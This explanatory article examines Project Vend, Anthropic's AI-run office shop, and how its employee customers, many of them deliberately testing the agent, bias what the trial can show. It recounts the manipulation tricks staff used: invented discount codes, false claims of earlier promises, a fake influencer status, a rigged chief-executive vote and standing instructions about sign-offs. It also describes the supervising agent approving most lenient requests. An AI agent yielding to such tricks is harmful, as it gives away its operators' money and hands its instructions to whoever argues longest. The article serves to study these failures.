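# Company employees as customers in field trials of AI shopkeeping agents

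## The office shop trials and who their customers were

An AI shopkeeping agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that is given tools, a memory and a budget and told to run a shop at a profit. Since 2025, a few companies that build these models have had small AI-run shops in their offices, where nearly all the customers are employees. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started the best documented trial, Project Vend, in March 2025 with Andon Labs, a small firm that evaluates AI systems for safety. A Claude model was still selling things to Anthropic's staff a year later.

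Most of what outsiders know about the trial comes from Anthropic, which published two reports titled *Project Vend*. The first, from June 2025, describes phase one, about a month of trading. The second, from December 2025, describes phase two, though Anthropic cautions that there was no clean break between the phases because work on the setup never stopped. Both reports are narratives with a few charts. Neither includes a customer count or sales log, so statements about who bought what, and why, rest on anecdotes and some totals.

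### The shop in phase one

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker report on the company, places it in the staff lunchroom beside a drinks buffet. On his first visit, in May 2025, he found Japanese cider and a bag of rotting potatoes for sale. *Нейросеть за прилавком* ("A neural network behind the counter", 2026), a feature in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, adds that an employee had brought the refrigerator from home and it had no lock. Customers paid by phone and helped themselves.

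Phase one ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to the business magazine Inc. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, with no special training as a shopkeeper. One of Andon's founders later remembered it as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's own report is the better authority. Anthropic called the agent Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to earn a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also gave the capacity of the machine and the storeroom. The part that Anthropic published does not identify the customers.

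Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers. Anthropic also told it that it need not keep to the usual office snacks and could branch out into more unusual items, a permission that mattered a great deal once the orders came in. For the work it had:

- a web search tool, for researching products to sell;
- an email tool, for requesting physical work and writing to wholesalers;
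- tools for keeping notes on such things as balances and projected cash flow, since the shop's full history would have overflowed the amount of text the model can process at once;
- a connection to Slack, the workplace chat service, through which employees could ask for products or report a delay;
- control of the prices on the checkout iPad.

Parts of this setup were simulated. The email tool could not reach the outside world. Messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge. Andon's staff also came to the office to restock the shelves, for an hourly fee mentioned in the agent's instructions. Claudius was told that it was emailing customers when it was actually talking to them on Slack. Apart from the customers, everyone the agent really dealt with was helping to run the experiment. The experimenters did not control most of the customers,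 so it is especially important to know who they were.

### Phase two and the time since

For phase two, Anthropic and Andon moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools. It got software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for checking prices and delivery times. It could also create payment links to collect money before ordering, and set itself reminders. It still could not pay for goods itself, so a human had to look at every purchase. Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation, so where the agent became harder to fool, the causes lie in the newer models, the tools, the instructions or the customers.

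Two other agents worked with Claudius. Seymour Cash served as its chief executive, set it targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and received its reports in a shared Slack channel. Clothius designed and ordered the T-shirts, hats and other custom merchandise that staff kept requesting. In *Reality*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast for AI engineers, Andon co-founder Axel Backlund says that a single agent with ten Slack conversations open at once had to jump between orders and served customers poorly. Andon therefore split Claudius into parallel branches with some shared memory, so that customers still felt they were talking with one shopkeeper.

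The business also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to shops in New York and London. Weeks when it lost money became rare. Anthropic opened the new sites because employees elsewhere felt left out, so the new customers worked for the same company. The expansion is at best weak evidence of how the agent would do with other kinds of customers.

The December 2025 report appears to be Anthropic's latest on Project Vend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published the following April, mentions the shop only in passing. It covers a separate trial, a one-week market in which Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees. It describes these employees as a "self-selected participant pool", a caveat that neither Project Vend report states as directly.

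The shop's later history is known only from interviews and press reports. *What happens when AI runs a store*, an item in the technology newsletter Sources, reports that the machine at Anthropic was still running in the spring of 2026, and that Andon by then had others in the offices of two rival developers, OpenAI and xAI. Backlund told Latent Space that newer models had come to divide the work sensibly, with Seymour Cash running new projects and Claudius handling daily requests, and that Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. His co-founder Lukas Petersson, interviewed for *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), said that after six months the shop was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. Petersson was talking about his own product, and the article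 includes no financial accounts to support his remarks.

### Why the shop stood in an AI company's office

Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon released in February 2025 in which a language model runs a vending machine business. Anthropic says it wanted to try a real shop because the economic usefulness of AI models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human help, and a small office shop is a fairly simple place to test that. Lewis-Kraus, who observed the company more closely than most reporters, thought the project also came from a desire to see what Claude was "like".

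Petersson explained on Latent Space how the shop ended up at Anthropic. Andon picks its projects by asking what would be fun, and running the simulation in real life sounded fun and perhaps scientifically useful. He thought the machine "would get vandalized" in public, so Andon took the idea to people it was already working with. Anthropic, which had been one of Andon's first clients, for tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models, offered the space. The first version took about three days to build because Andon reused nearly all the simulation's code and replaced only the simulated parts, such as the sales.

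In this account, the customers were whoever worked where the shop was placed, and nobody chose them. Worry about vandals is a reasonable argument for putting an unlocked, unattended refrigerator indoors, but an insurance company's office would have been just as safe. The shop went into an AI laboratory because of Andon's client list. When one of the podcast's hosts asked how real people differed from the simulation, Backlund answered that humans are "out of distribution", meaning that they behave in ways the simulation did not cover. The host added that this was especially true of people who work at Anthropic and are trying to test Claude, and Petersson agreed that "the distribution of humans here is very narrow."

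The office is still a defensible site. Customers who are good at making the model fail are of some use to a company that wants to know how it fails, and the company can watch its own office more closely than a street corner. The site is a problem only when someone treats the shop's results as a forecast for shops in general.

### Who the customers were

Hardly anyone except employees could have walked into the shop. When Lewis-Kraus visited, Anthropic closed all but two of its ten floors to outsiders, and he had a chaperone even on the tenth, where the café lay outside the security line. The usual figure for the share of customers who were staff is 99%. It comes from an employee who was questioning a special discount for Anthropic employees and told Claudius that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius agreed, and Anthropic quotes the remark without correcting it, but the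 employee was making an argument and nobody seems to have counted. The evidence supports only "almost all". The number of possible customers is even less certain. One of the hosts of Latent Space guessed that there were 1,000 people in the building, and the founders did not dispute it.

Unlike ordinary vending machine customers, these customers worked for the company that had made the shopkeeper and knew that the shop was an experiment. Many of them presumably knew a good deal about how language models behave. They also had little need for the shop. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free. People who only wanted a cold drink had little reason to deal with Claudius, so its customers were more likely to want something unusual or to want the conversation.

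Unlike customers of an ordinary vending machine, employees could haggle with the shopkeeper. They could write to it from their desks as often as they liked, and each message was free and took only the time to type. Colleagues could see much of the conversation and joined in. One person's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube made the cubes popular. In phase two, an engineer had nearly persuaded the agents to sign a contract that US law forbids when another employee, who had seen the exchange, pointed out that it was illegal.

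The staff affected the results by helping Claudius as well as by making trouble for it. One employee suggested that it take advance orders for special items, and Claudius then announced this to everyone as a "Custom Concierge" service. Others warned it about the free Coke Zero and about its discounts.

The customers turned the shop into a business that took orders, which it had not been designed to do. Backlund says that he and Petersson had expected Claudius to choose snacks, watch which ones sold, and try out variations. Instead, requests over Slack for odd specialty items produced most of the engagement and most of what Andon learned. Petersson had imagined something closer to an entrepreneur, who hears a request and waits to see whether five other people want the same thing. Claudius behaved more like an assistant and tried to fetch whatever anyone asked for. Petersson blames the way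 models were trained at the time, and he may well be right, but this tendency is most visible when customers keep making requests.

### The terms, and the question

*Staff customers* here are employees of the company whose model runs the shop, when they buy from it or talk to it. A *good-faith customer* deals with the shop to get a product at an acceptable price. An *adversarial customer* is trying to make the shop fail, or to get goods on terms it should refuse. The labels describe what someone is doing at the time, so the same employee could order lunch in good faith one day and present a forged discount the next. A lot of what staff did probably falls between the two, since a person can want a metal cube and also enjoy talking the price down.

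*Red teaming* is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Anthropic conceded that its employees were "not entirely typical customers" in phase one and had tried to get Claudius to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. In its December report on phase two, Anthropic wrote that the staff were having fun but were also helping to red team the setup. When their efforts slackened, the company gave the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal to continue the red teaming. Anthropic concluded that Claudius had become much better at good-faith business but was still an easy target for its more adversarial testers.

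*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds for people and settings outside the study. How much of it Project Vend needs depends on the claim. The claim that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could be talked into giving goods away needs none, because it happened in the trial. But Anthropic also drew wider conclusions. In June 2025 it wrote that it would not hire Claudius if it were going into the office vending market, and in December it asked whether the improved agent was ready to run a vending machine in the reader's own workplace and answered "Not quite". These conclusions need external validity because they concern shops where most customers do not work for an AI company.

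Some of the results seem easy to attribute to the agent rather than its customers. For a time in phase one, Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist, which would have gone wrong for anyone who tried to pay. A discount that an employee spent an afternoon arguing for is harder to attribute, because it required both a model that would grant it and a customer willing to spend that long on it.

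## How the mix of customers enters the measured result

Simple arithmetic can separate how well an agent does with each kind of customer from how often each kind turns up. Sort a shop's requests by the type of customer who made them. Let w_g be the share of all requests that come from type g, and let m_g be the shop's average profit or loss on a request of that type. The average result per request, R, is the sum over all the types:

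R = Σ w_g × m_g

The shares w_g make up the *customer mix*. They depend mainly on the shop's location and who can reach it, while the averages m_g depend on both the agent and the customers. The shop's total profit combines the shares and the averages, so readers cannot separate them from that figure alone.

In a hypothetical example, a shop has three types of customer. Good-faith customers bring in an average of $1.50 per request. Discount-seekers want the product but argue the price down, which costs the shop 50 cents per request. Deliberate testers cost it an average of $12 per request, because most get nothing but a few leave with something expensive. With these averages, the same agent would earn less per request in an office with many testers than in one with hardly any.

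| Customer type | Average result per request | Share, many testers | Effect on R | Share, few testers | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith | +$1.50 | 70% | +$1.05 | 94.5% | +$1.42 |
| Discount-seeker | −$0.50 | 20% | −$0.10 | 5% | −$0.03 |
| Deliberate tester | −$12.00 | 10% | −$1.20 | 0.5% | −$0.06 |
| All requests | | 100% | **−$0.25** | 100% | **+$1.33** |

The agent loses an average of 25 cents a request in one office and earns $1.33 in the other, although it treats each type of customer the same way in both. Testers account for $1.14 of the $1.58 gap, even though they send only 10% of requests in the office where they are more common. Moving one percentage point of requests from good-faith customers to testers costs the shop 13.5 cents a request, while moving it to discount-seekers costs 2 cents. If good-faith customers and discount-seekers stay in a ratio of 7 to 2,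 the shop breaks even when testers send about 8% of requests. An error of a few percentage points in forecasting the share of testers can therefore turn a predicted profit into a loss, while even a large error in the share of discount-seekers has little effect.

The shares are percentages of requests, which can differ considerably from percentages of customers. For example, 70 good-faith customers and 20 discount-seekers who each write once, plus one tester who writes ten times, produce the 70/20/10 mix, although the tester is only one of 91 people. Since messages to Claudius were free, even an exact list of its customers would not be enough to work out the mix.

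Comparisons over time have the same problem. If engineers taught the agent in the example to refuse every tester, testers would cost nothing, and the average in the office with many testers would rise to 95 cents. Moving the unimproved agent to the other office would raise its average more than this complete fix would. In phase two of Project Vend, the agent got newer models and tools while staff tested it less, so the shop's recovery reflects changes in both m_g and w_g. Anthropic has not published either by customer type, so outsiders cannot work out how much each contributed.

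### Many attempts at a rare weakness

The number of testers also affects which weaknesses come to light at all. Say that each attempt to fool the agent has a probability p of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of another. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of working (p = 2%), one customer who tries five times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty colleagues who try seven times each make 140 attempts, and the chance that at least one works is about 94%. That chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt.

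In the hypothetical office where testers send 10% of requests, those 140 attempts arrive within the first 1,400 requests. If testers send only 0.5%, the same number of attempts takes 28,000 requests. A small shop might close before serving that many, but a chain of 1,000 shops could serve them in a day or two. This is a good reason not to dismiss a weakness just because it took many persistent engineers to find it.

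Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the problem of scale that developers face when they test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions. In their formula, attempt i succeeds with probability p_i, which can differ between attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). They also found that many queries have a small chance of producing a behaviour that the model rarely shows, so sending the same message again can work even if the model refused it the first time.

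On their account, much of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest chance of success. To use invented numbers again, if 139 idle attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 13%. One more attempt, by someone who knows how language models fail and has a 50% chance, raises that to about 56%. An AI company's employees probably make more attempts than other customers would, and better ones, but a formula with one fixed p accounts only for the larger number of attempts.

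### When people copy what worked

Colleagues who can read each other's messages do not make independent attempts, because they can copy what works. Suppose that attempts succeed 2% of the time until somebody finds a trick, and that everyone then uses the trick, which works half the time. Copying leaves the chance of at least one success in 140 attempts at 94%, but raises the expected number of successes from about 3 to about 47. The shop's log would then contain about 47 failures by the agent, but they would expose only one new weakness, which one repair might fix.

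Staff also tell each other about refusals. Those who have seen the agent reject an obvious trick can start with a less obvious one, so as a group they try a wider range of tricks than the same number of strangers who all begin with the same idea. At the other extreme, 140 people might all try an identical trick on an agent, where the trick either always works or never does. If there is a 2% chance that it always works, the chance that at least one of the 140 attempts works is also 2%, the same as for a single attempt.

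Claudius's customers sometimes acted together. Petersson recalled on Latent Space that one employee got his friends to vote him in as Claudius's chief executive. Counting each friend's vote as a separate failure of the agent would make little sense. More generally, estimating p from the number of successful tricks in Anthropic's office requires knowing who had seen whose messages.

### When one customer changes the shop for the rest

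Copying is one form of *interference*, in which one customer's behaviour changes the result for another. Interference can also happen through the shop itself. Most standard analyses of experiments assume no interference. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the assumption that each unit's outcome depends only on the treatment that unit received.

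When Airbnb raised some hosts' fees in an experiment, Holtz and his colleagues tested how much the measured effect depended on the way fees were assigned. They grouped similar listings into clusters, then randomly assigned fees to individual listings in a quarter of the clusters and to whole clusters in the rest. When fees were assigned to individual listings, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing over the experiment. The estimated loss was nearly 20% smaller when whole clusters had the same fee. Competition probably explains the difference. If a guest avoids a listing with the higher fee and books a similar one nearby, the gap in bookings between the two overstates the effect of raising everyone's fee.

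Interference could well be stronger among customers of one office refrigerator than among Airbnb's guests, who choose from a great many listings, although no one seems to have measured it. The refrigerator's customers share almost everything. They pay on the same iPad and buy from the same few shelves, and an item given away leaves the agent with less money for the next order. Anthropic reported that in phase one, many customers got their quotes reduced after the fact because of discounts Claudius had already given. Earlier conversations also carry over into later ones through the agent's notes and its context, the text the model has available when it answers. Splitting Claudius into parallel branches in phase two presumably reduced this carryover without eliminating it.

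This can happen without a hostile user. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied agents that serve several users from one shared memory or conversation history. In their opening example, a user asks a medical database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. A later user who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets a wrong answer, with no sign that it is wrong.

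The researchers ran tasks that the agent completed correctly by itself, with and without an earlier user's harmless exchange in the shared record. The exchange changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the data. In a simulated Slack workspace, the setting closest to Claudius's, the figure was 57%. The researchers wrote the earlier exchanges by hand to be capable of misleading, and the model was GPT-4o, an older one, so these are not rates to expect in a working shop, but they do show that one user's harmless exchange can change the outcome of another user's task. A shopkeeping agent might similarly turn a fair refund for one late parcel into a standing discount for everyone.

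With interference, each average m_g in the formula depends on the whole mix of customers, not only on the agent and the type of customer. In the invented office with 10% testers, the discounts they win might spread until good-faith customers bring in $1.00 a request instead of $1.50. The shop's average would then fall from −$0.25 to −$0.60, and the accounts would show the extra 35-cent loss as a poor result with good-faith customers. To attribute that loss to the testers, an analyst would have to know where the discounts came from.

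The effect can also go the other way. Some customers protect the shop from others, as the employee who objected to the unlawful contract did. An agent that has just caught several tricksters may become more careful with everybody, which could save it money or drive away honest customers, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

Running an old and a new agent side by side in the same office might not show which is better if both learned from the same records. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, 2023) defines "symbiosis bias" as the distortion that arises when two recommendation systems under comparison learn from each other's data, and reports evidence of it from a large live test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which one group of users received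 more recently published content. Users in the other group, whose algorithm had not changed, also began to consume more of it.

They prove that such sharing can make the worse system look better. An algorithm that always repeats whatever has sold best so far does badly alone, because it never collects data on anything else. Next to a rival that tries new things, it can use the rival's results without running the experiments itself, and it can outperform the rival. Project Vend's agents are not this simple, but an agent that rarely tried new products would gain much the same advantage if it could read the sales notes of one that tried them often.

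### Reweighting the result for other customers

If a trial did measure each m_g, there would be an obvious way to predict how the agent would do elsewhere. Keep the averages from the trial and replace the trial's customer mix with the mix of the new place. Writing v_g for the shares in the new place, the estimate is

R_new = Σ v_g × m_g

This method, which statisticians call post-stratification, turned the invented −$0.25 into +$1.33. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) describes it as the simple option when the types are few and distinct. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) has the equivalent formula for two populations that differ only in age, which averages the experiment's effects at each age over the age distribution of the new population.

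Most of this literature concerns medicine and public policy, where trial participants seldom resemble everyone who will get the treatment. Researchers distinguish between generalising a result, from a sample to a larger population that includes it, and transporting a result, to a population at least partly outside the one studied. Using results from Anthropic's staff to predict results among an insurance office's customers is transporting. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) argue that researchers must justify this by stating how the two populations differ and deriving from those differences whether the result can be transported at all. Whether a result can be transported by reweighting depends on two conditions.

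**Each type must occur in the sample.** Every kind of customer who will use the new shop must have had some chance of appearing in the trial, a condition statisticians call positivity. Otherwise there is no m_g to reweight. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) gives an example using body mass index (BMI). Results from patients with a BMI above 35 cannot be reweighted to fit people who are only at risk of obesity, because none of those people has a BMI that high.

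Some types of customer are missing entirely from Anthropic's office. The trial there had no passers-by, no strangers who might steal from an unlocked refrigerator, and presumably few or no customers who had never used a chatbot or did not realise that the shopkeeper was one. A longer trial in the same office would not add them. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of structural gap from groups that are missing by chance in a small sample. When the gap is structural, the analyst must either add assumptions that cannot be checked against the data or make predictions for a narrower population.

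Customer types that are scarce in the trial, but not absent, also cause problems. People who just wanted a cold drink may have sent Claudius very few requests, but they would account for the bulk of sales at most vending machines. If 5 of a trial's 500 requests come from such people, who would make up 60% of requests in the new shop, those five requests get 60% of the weight in the estimate. If the result of a single request typically varies by about $3, those five alone add an error of about 80 cents to a prediction of only about a dollar. Degtiar and Rose warn that weighting performs poorly in this situation.

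Customers of the same type must behave alike in both shops. This condition, called exchangeability, means that once the analyst knows a customer's type, knowing which shop the customer used should not help predict the result. The condition is doubtful for every type of customer in an office shop at an AI company. For example, a discount-seeker there may know which arguments tend to sway a language model and can spend half an afternoon trying them for fun, while one in an insurance office may ask once and give up.

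Good-faith customers are a less obvious problem than testers, and possibly a bigger one. Many of Claudius's good-faith customers wanted odd special orders. Suppose that the invented $1.50 came mostly from those orders, and that good-faith customers elsewhere buy crisps, which bring in 40 cents. The shop with few testers would then earn about 29 cents a request, not the $1.33 that reweighting predicts. Testers make the agent look worse than it would elsewhere, but other differences between staff and ordinary customers could make it look better. Correcting only for testers may therefore overestimate how well the agent would do elsewhere.

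The natural response is to use finer types, for example by treating buyers of crisps and buyers of metal cubes separately. This makes it more plausible that each type behaves the same way everywhere, but it leaves fewer requests in each group and soon none in some. Degtiar and Rose describe the same trade-off between the bias that remains with too few groups and the empty groups that result from too many.

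Dividing customers into finer types cannot remove the main difference between Anthropic's trial and an ordinary office, which is that nearly everyone in the trial worked for the company that built the shopkeeper. Degtiar and Rose point out that analysts applying results from one population to another cannot adjust for a trait that separates the two completely, such as the type of hospital when results from teaching hospitals are applied to community clinics. Working for the company may itself change how people treat the agent, but the trial included almost no other customers from whom to estimate that effect.

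Customers are also hard to classify because their motives have to be inferred from their messages. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* includes a case in which two populations have the same ages but differ in how a measured trait depends on age. Reweighting by the trait would correct for an age difference that does not exist, so the case needs a different formula. The message "Can I have this for free?" may be a similarly unreliable sign of motive. From an Anthropic engineer it is quite likely a test, while from an office worker elsewhere it may be a joke or a sincere question about a promotion. An analyst who classified customers by this wording could group people with different motives together.

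The new shares v_g also need a source. Medical researchers can often look up the ages and illnesses of the patients they want to predict for. An ordinary vending machine, however, takes no messages, so its sales records cannot show how many of its customers would haggle or try tricks if it could answer them. Until shopkeeping agents have served ordinary offices for some time, any figure for v_g is a guess, including the invented 94.5/5/0.5.

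Even if both conditions held, reweighting would also require that there be no interference. Degtiar and Rose list this among the assumptions, and include the requirement that outcomes not depend on what proportion of people the study selected. In the example where testers' discounts spread, the trial records $1.00 for good-faith customers, and reweighting to the office with few testers predicts 86 cents a request. The true figure there would be close to $1.33, because so few testers would produce hardly any discounts to spread.

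Degtiar and Rose note that a weaker version of exchangeability is enough when only the difference between two treatments matters, so comparing two agents requires weaker assumptions than forecasting one agent's profit. If staff customers worsen the results of an old model and a new one by the same amount, the comparison still holds in another office. But a newer model may well improve most with adversarial customers, as Anthropic hoped, and then the size of the improvement depends on how many customers are adversarial.

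Degtiar and Rose repeat three recommendations by the statistician Elizabeth Tipton for cases where the conditions fail. Researchers can narrow the population they speak about until it matches the one they studied, they can keep the wider population and say plainly that they are extrapolating, or they may have to run another study. For Project Vend, the narrow population would be something like shops in the offices of AI companies, which is a small market.

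## Bargaining, tricks and deliberate testing by staff

Most of the exploitation in phase one began as ordinary haggling. An employee asked for something in Slack, Claudius quoted a price, and the employee argued for a lower one. Claudius often agreed and in many cases issued a discount code. When other employees cited these codes, Claudius cut prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Anthropic describes the codes as "numerous" but doesn't report how many codes or free items there were or estimate what they cost.

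Employees did not need elaborate arguments to get discounts. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claudius often gave way to appeals to fairness, such as "It's not fair for him to get the discount code and not me." The complaint has some merit, because a shop that charges two colleagues different prices for no reason is treating one of them worse. But Claudius could also have treated them equally by withdrawing the code. Each time it extended the code instead, it gave other employees another reason to ask for it. Taking 10% off one $20 order costs a shop $2. If 30 colleagues then get the same discount on orders of the same size just by citing the first one, the shop loses another $60.

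Some employees made up a status or a history. In a video from Anthropic, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, one recalls convincing Claudius that they were the company's "preeminent legal influencer". Claudius created a code that gave the employee's followers 10% off. When somebody bought something expensive and mentioned the code, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube as a reward. Colleagues then claimed to be influencers too, or looked for other ways to get coupons. Companies pay for referrals to bring in new customers, but nearly everyone who could use this shop already worked in the building.

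Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that another employee, a member of his team, tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming it had promised a discount earlier. Staff also made up discount codes, according to Lewis-Kraus, and one of them got 100% off. Accepting an invented code is a different mistake from issuing real ones too freely. An ordinary online checkout would reject an invented code because it checks codes against a list, and Anthropic's description of the phase one tools mentions no such list.

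### A 25% discount for nearly everyone

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. Anthropic does not say who first suggested this. Shops commonly offer staff discounts, which cost little when most customers are not staff. If employees are 5% of customers and each customer buys goods with the same total list price, a 25% staff discount lowers the average price by only 1.25%.

In Claudius's shop, an employee pointed out, 99% of the customers were Anthropic employees. Taking that rough figure at face value, and again assuming equal purchases at list price, the average price falls by

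0.99 × 25% = 24.75%

If a product costs the shop $3 and sells for $4, a markup of one third, an employee with the 25% discount pays $3 and the shop makes no profit. Out of every 100 sales, 99 bring in no profit and one brings in $1, so the average profit is one cent per sale before the shop pays Andon Labs for restocking. A product with a smaller markup sells at a loss to employees. In general, a discount of d cancels a markup of d / (1 − d), which is 33% for a 25% discount and 11% for the influencer's 10%.

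Claudius could have kept the discount and raised its list prices. An increase of about 33% would have restored the original average price, with employees paying almost exactly what they had before and the occasional outsider paying a third more. A human shopkeeper might do this cynically to make staff feel appreciated, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claudius thought of it.

When the employee questioned the discount, Claudius replied "You make an excellent point!" and said that having so many Anthropic customers brought both opportunities and challenges. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its pricing and end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

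The relapse is less surprising given that Claudius announced the policy in a message, and Anthropic describes no setting that would have blocked new codes afterwards. The policy lasted only as long as Claudius turned down every customer who asked for an exception. Suppose it got ten such requests a day and had a 95% chance of refusing each one, which would have been a great improvement. The chance of granting no exceptions in three days would be 0.95^30, or about 21%. The first exception would then give the next customer a precedent to cite. Anthropic also says that learning and memory were substantial problems in phase one, so Claudius may not have had access to its own decision when the next request arrived.

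The customer mix made this mistake expensive, but Claudius had the information to avoid it. An employee had told it the percentage, and Claudius had agreed with the point but failed to stick to the conclusion.

### Gold bars, sign-offs and an election

In phase two, as better prompts made unwise discounts rarer, staff moved on to other tricks. Anthropic reports that some tried to buy gold bars below market value. Gold has a public price and is easy to resell, so someone who buys a $2,000 bar at 5% off can make about $100 by reselling it, minus the cost of the sale. This makes the gold scheme closer to ordinary commercial exploitation than the other known staff tricks. A discounted tungsten cube, for example, is mostly useful as a paperweight. Anthropic does not say whether anyone got the gold, but a human had to look at every purchase, which would have made the scheme hard to carry out.

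Staff also persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. This cost the shop nothing and would not appear in its accounts, but it may be more worrying than a discount because it changed how Claudius dealt with every customer, not just one sale. If Claudius would accept a standing instruction about emoji from a customer, it might also accept one about refunds, although Anthropic does not report that anyone achieved this.

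The strangest case was the vote on a name for the new chief executive, which Andon had asked Claudius to hold democratically among the staff. In Anthropic's account, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir had been elected to run the business. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen for the job.

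Petersson told the story differently on Latent Space. In his version, someone who wanted the name "Jimmy Apples" convinced Claudius that it was talking to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that every Apple employee had voted for the name. The name received 164,000 votes, and Claudius called this revolutionary for democracy. Later, another man argued that the vote was really about who should be chief executive and that he was the best choice. He got his friends to vote for him, won, and resigned the next day.

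The two accounts could describe different parts of the same episode, since Petersson remembered hundreds of messages in the thread. But they conflict on how it ended. Anthropic says the overseers stepped in, while Petersson says the winner resigned. They also differ on the cause. In Anthropic's account, Claudius drifted from choosing a name to filling an office after a joke about a name, whereas Petersson described a candidate who deliberately talked Claudius into the change and had real votes from friends. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable on details, because the company published it in 2025, while Petersson was speaking from memory the following year and said he could not recall how the name Seymour Cash came about.

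The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* gives a third version, in which Claudius strips power from a sitting AI chief executive. But Anthropic's wording suggests that Seymour Cash had not yet taken over as chief executive.

In both accounts, Claudius counted votes it could not verify and let its customers decide who its boss was. The experimenters were partly responsible. Ordinary shops do not ask customers to vote on management matters, and an election held in a chat channel full of people who enjoyed testing the agent was likely to be rigged.

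### What Seymour Cash changed

Andon added the chief executive because of the discounts. Petersson said that Claudius was not prioritizing the finances, so Andon created another agent to monitor it and very firmly instructed that agent to put profit first. In a message to Claudius that Anthropic published, Seymour Cash says that it must approve all financial decisions and that no price may fall below a 50% margin. If margin means the share of the price that is profit, a product that costs $3 must sell for at least $6. With a 25% discount, the shop would still earn $1.50.

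Anthropic reports that after Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or about 89% of the requests. Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both give up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount may give up only part of it.

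Without the starting numbers and the amounts, we can't tell from these changes whether staff were getting less out of the shop. The following figures are invented, except for the changes in number, which match those Anthropic reports.

| Concession | Average cost | Number before | Number after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $3 | 100 | 20 | $300 | $60 |
| Free items | $10 | 20 | 10 | $200 | $100 |
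| Refunds | $15 | 10 | 30 | $150 | $450 |
| Store credits | $10 | 10 | 20 | $100 | $200 |
| Total | | 140 | 80 | **$750** | **$810** |

Here the shop makes 43% fewer concessions, but they cost it 8% more. If the shop had initially given half as many refunds and credits, the total cost would have fallen from $625 to $485. Both results fit what Anthropic published.

Some of the refunds must have been deserved, for instance when a parcel was late or the wrong item came, and a shop that sells more tends to make more refunds. The tripling therefore does not prove that hagglers switched from asking for discounts to asking for refunds, although a customer who learned that discounts now needed approval would have had good reason to do so.

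The figures also leave out anything not counted as a concession. For example, a price that is too low from the start is not a discount. Seymour Cash was itself ready to go ahead with the unlawful onion contract, and neither the election nor the sign-offs would fall under any of the four headings.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in discounts was due to Seymour, the chief executive agent, because the models, tools, prompts and customers' behaviour were changing too. Anthropic concluded that Seymour had not helped much and might even have got in the way, and that the shop may have started making money in spite of it. In Anthropic's video, an employee says only that the business stabilised after the new agents were introduced and other changes were made to the agents' setup.

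Axel Backlund explained on Latent Space how so many requests got through. Seymour would start out strict about margins. Claudius would reply that this particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. Their views converged as they talked. The customer's story had already persuaded Claudius, which then repeated it to Seymour, an agent running on the same underlying model.

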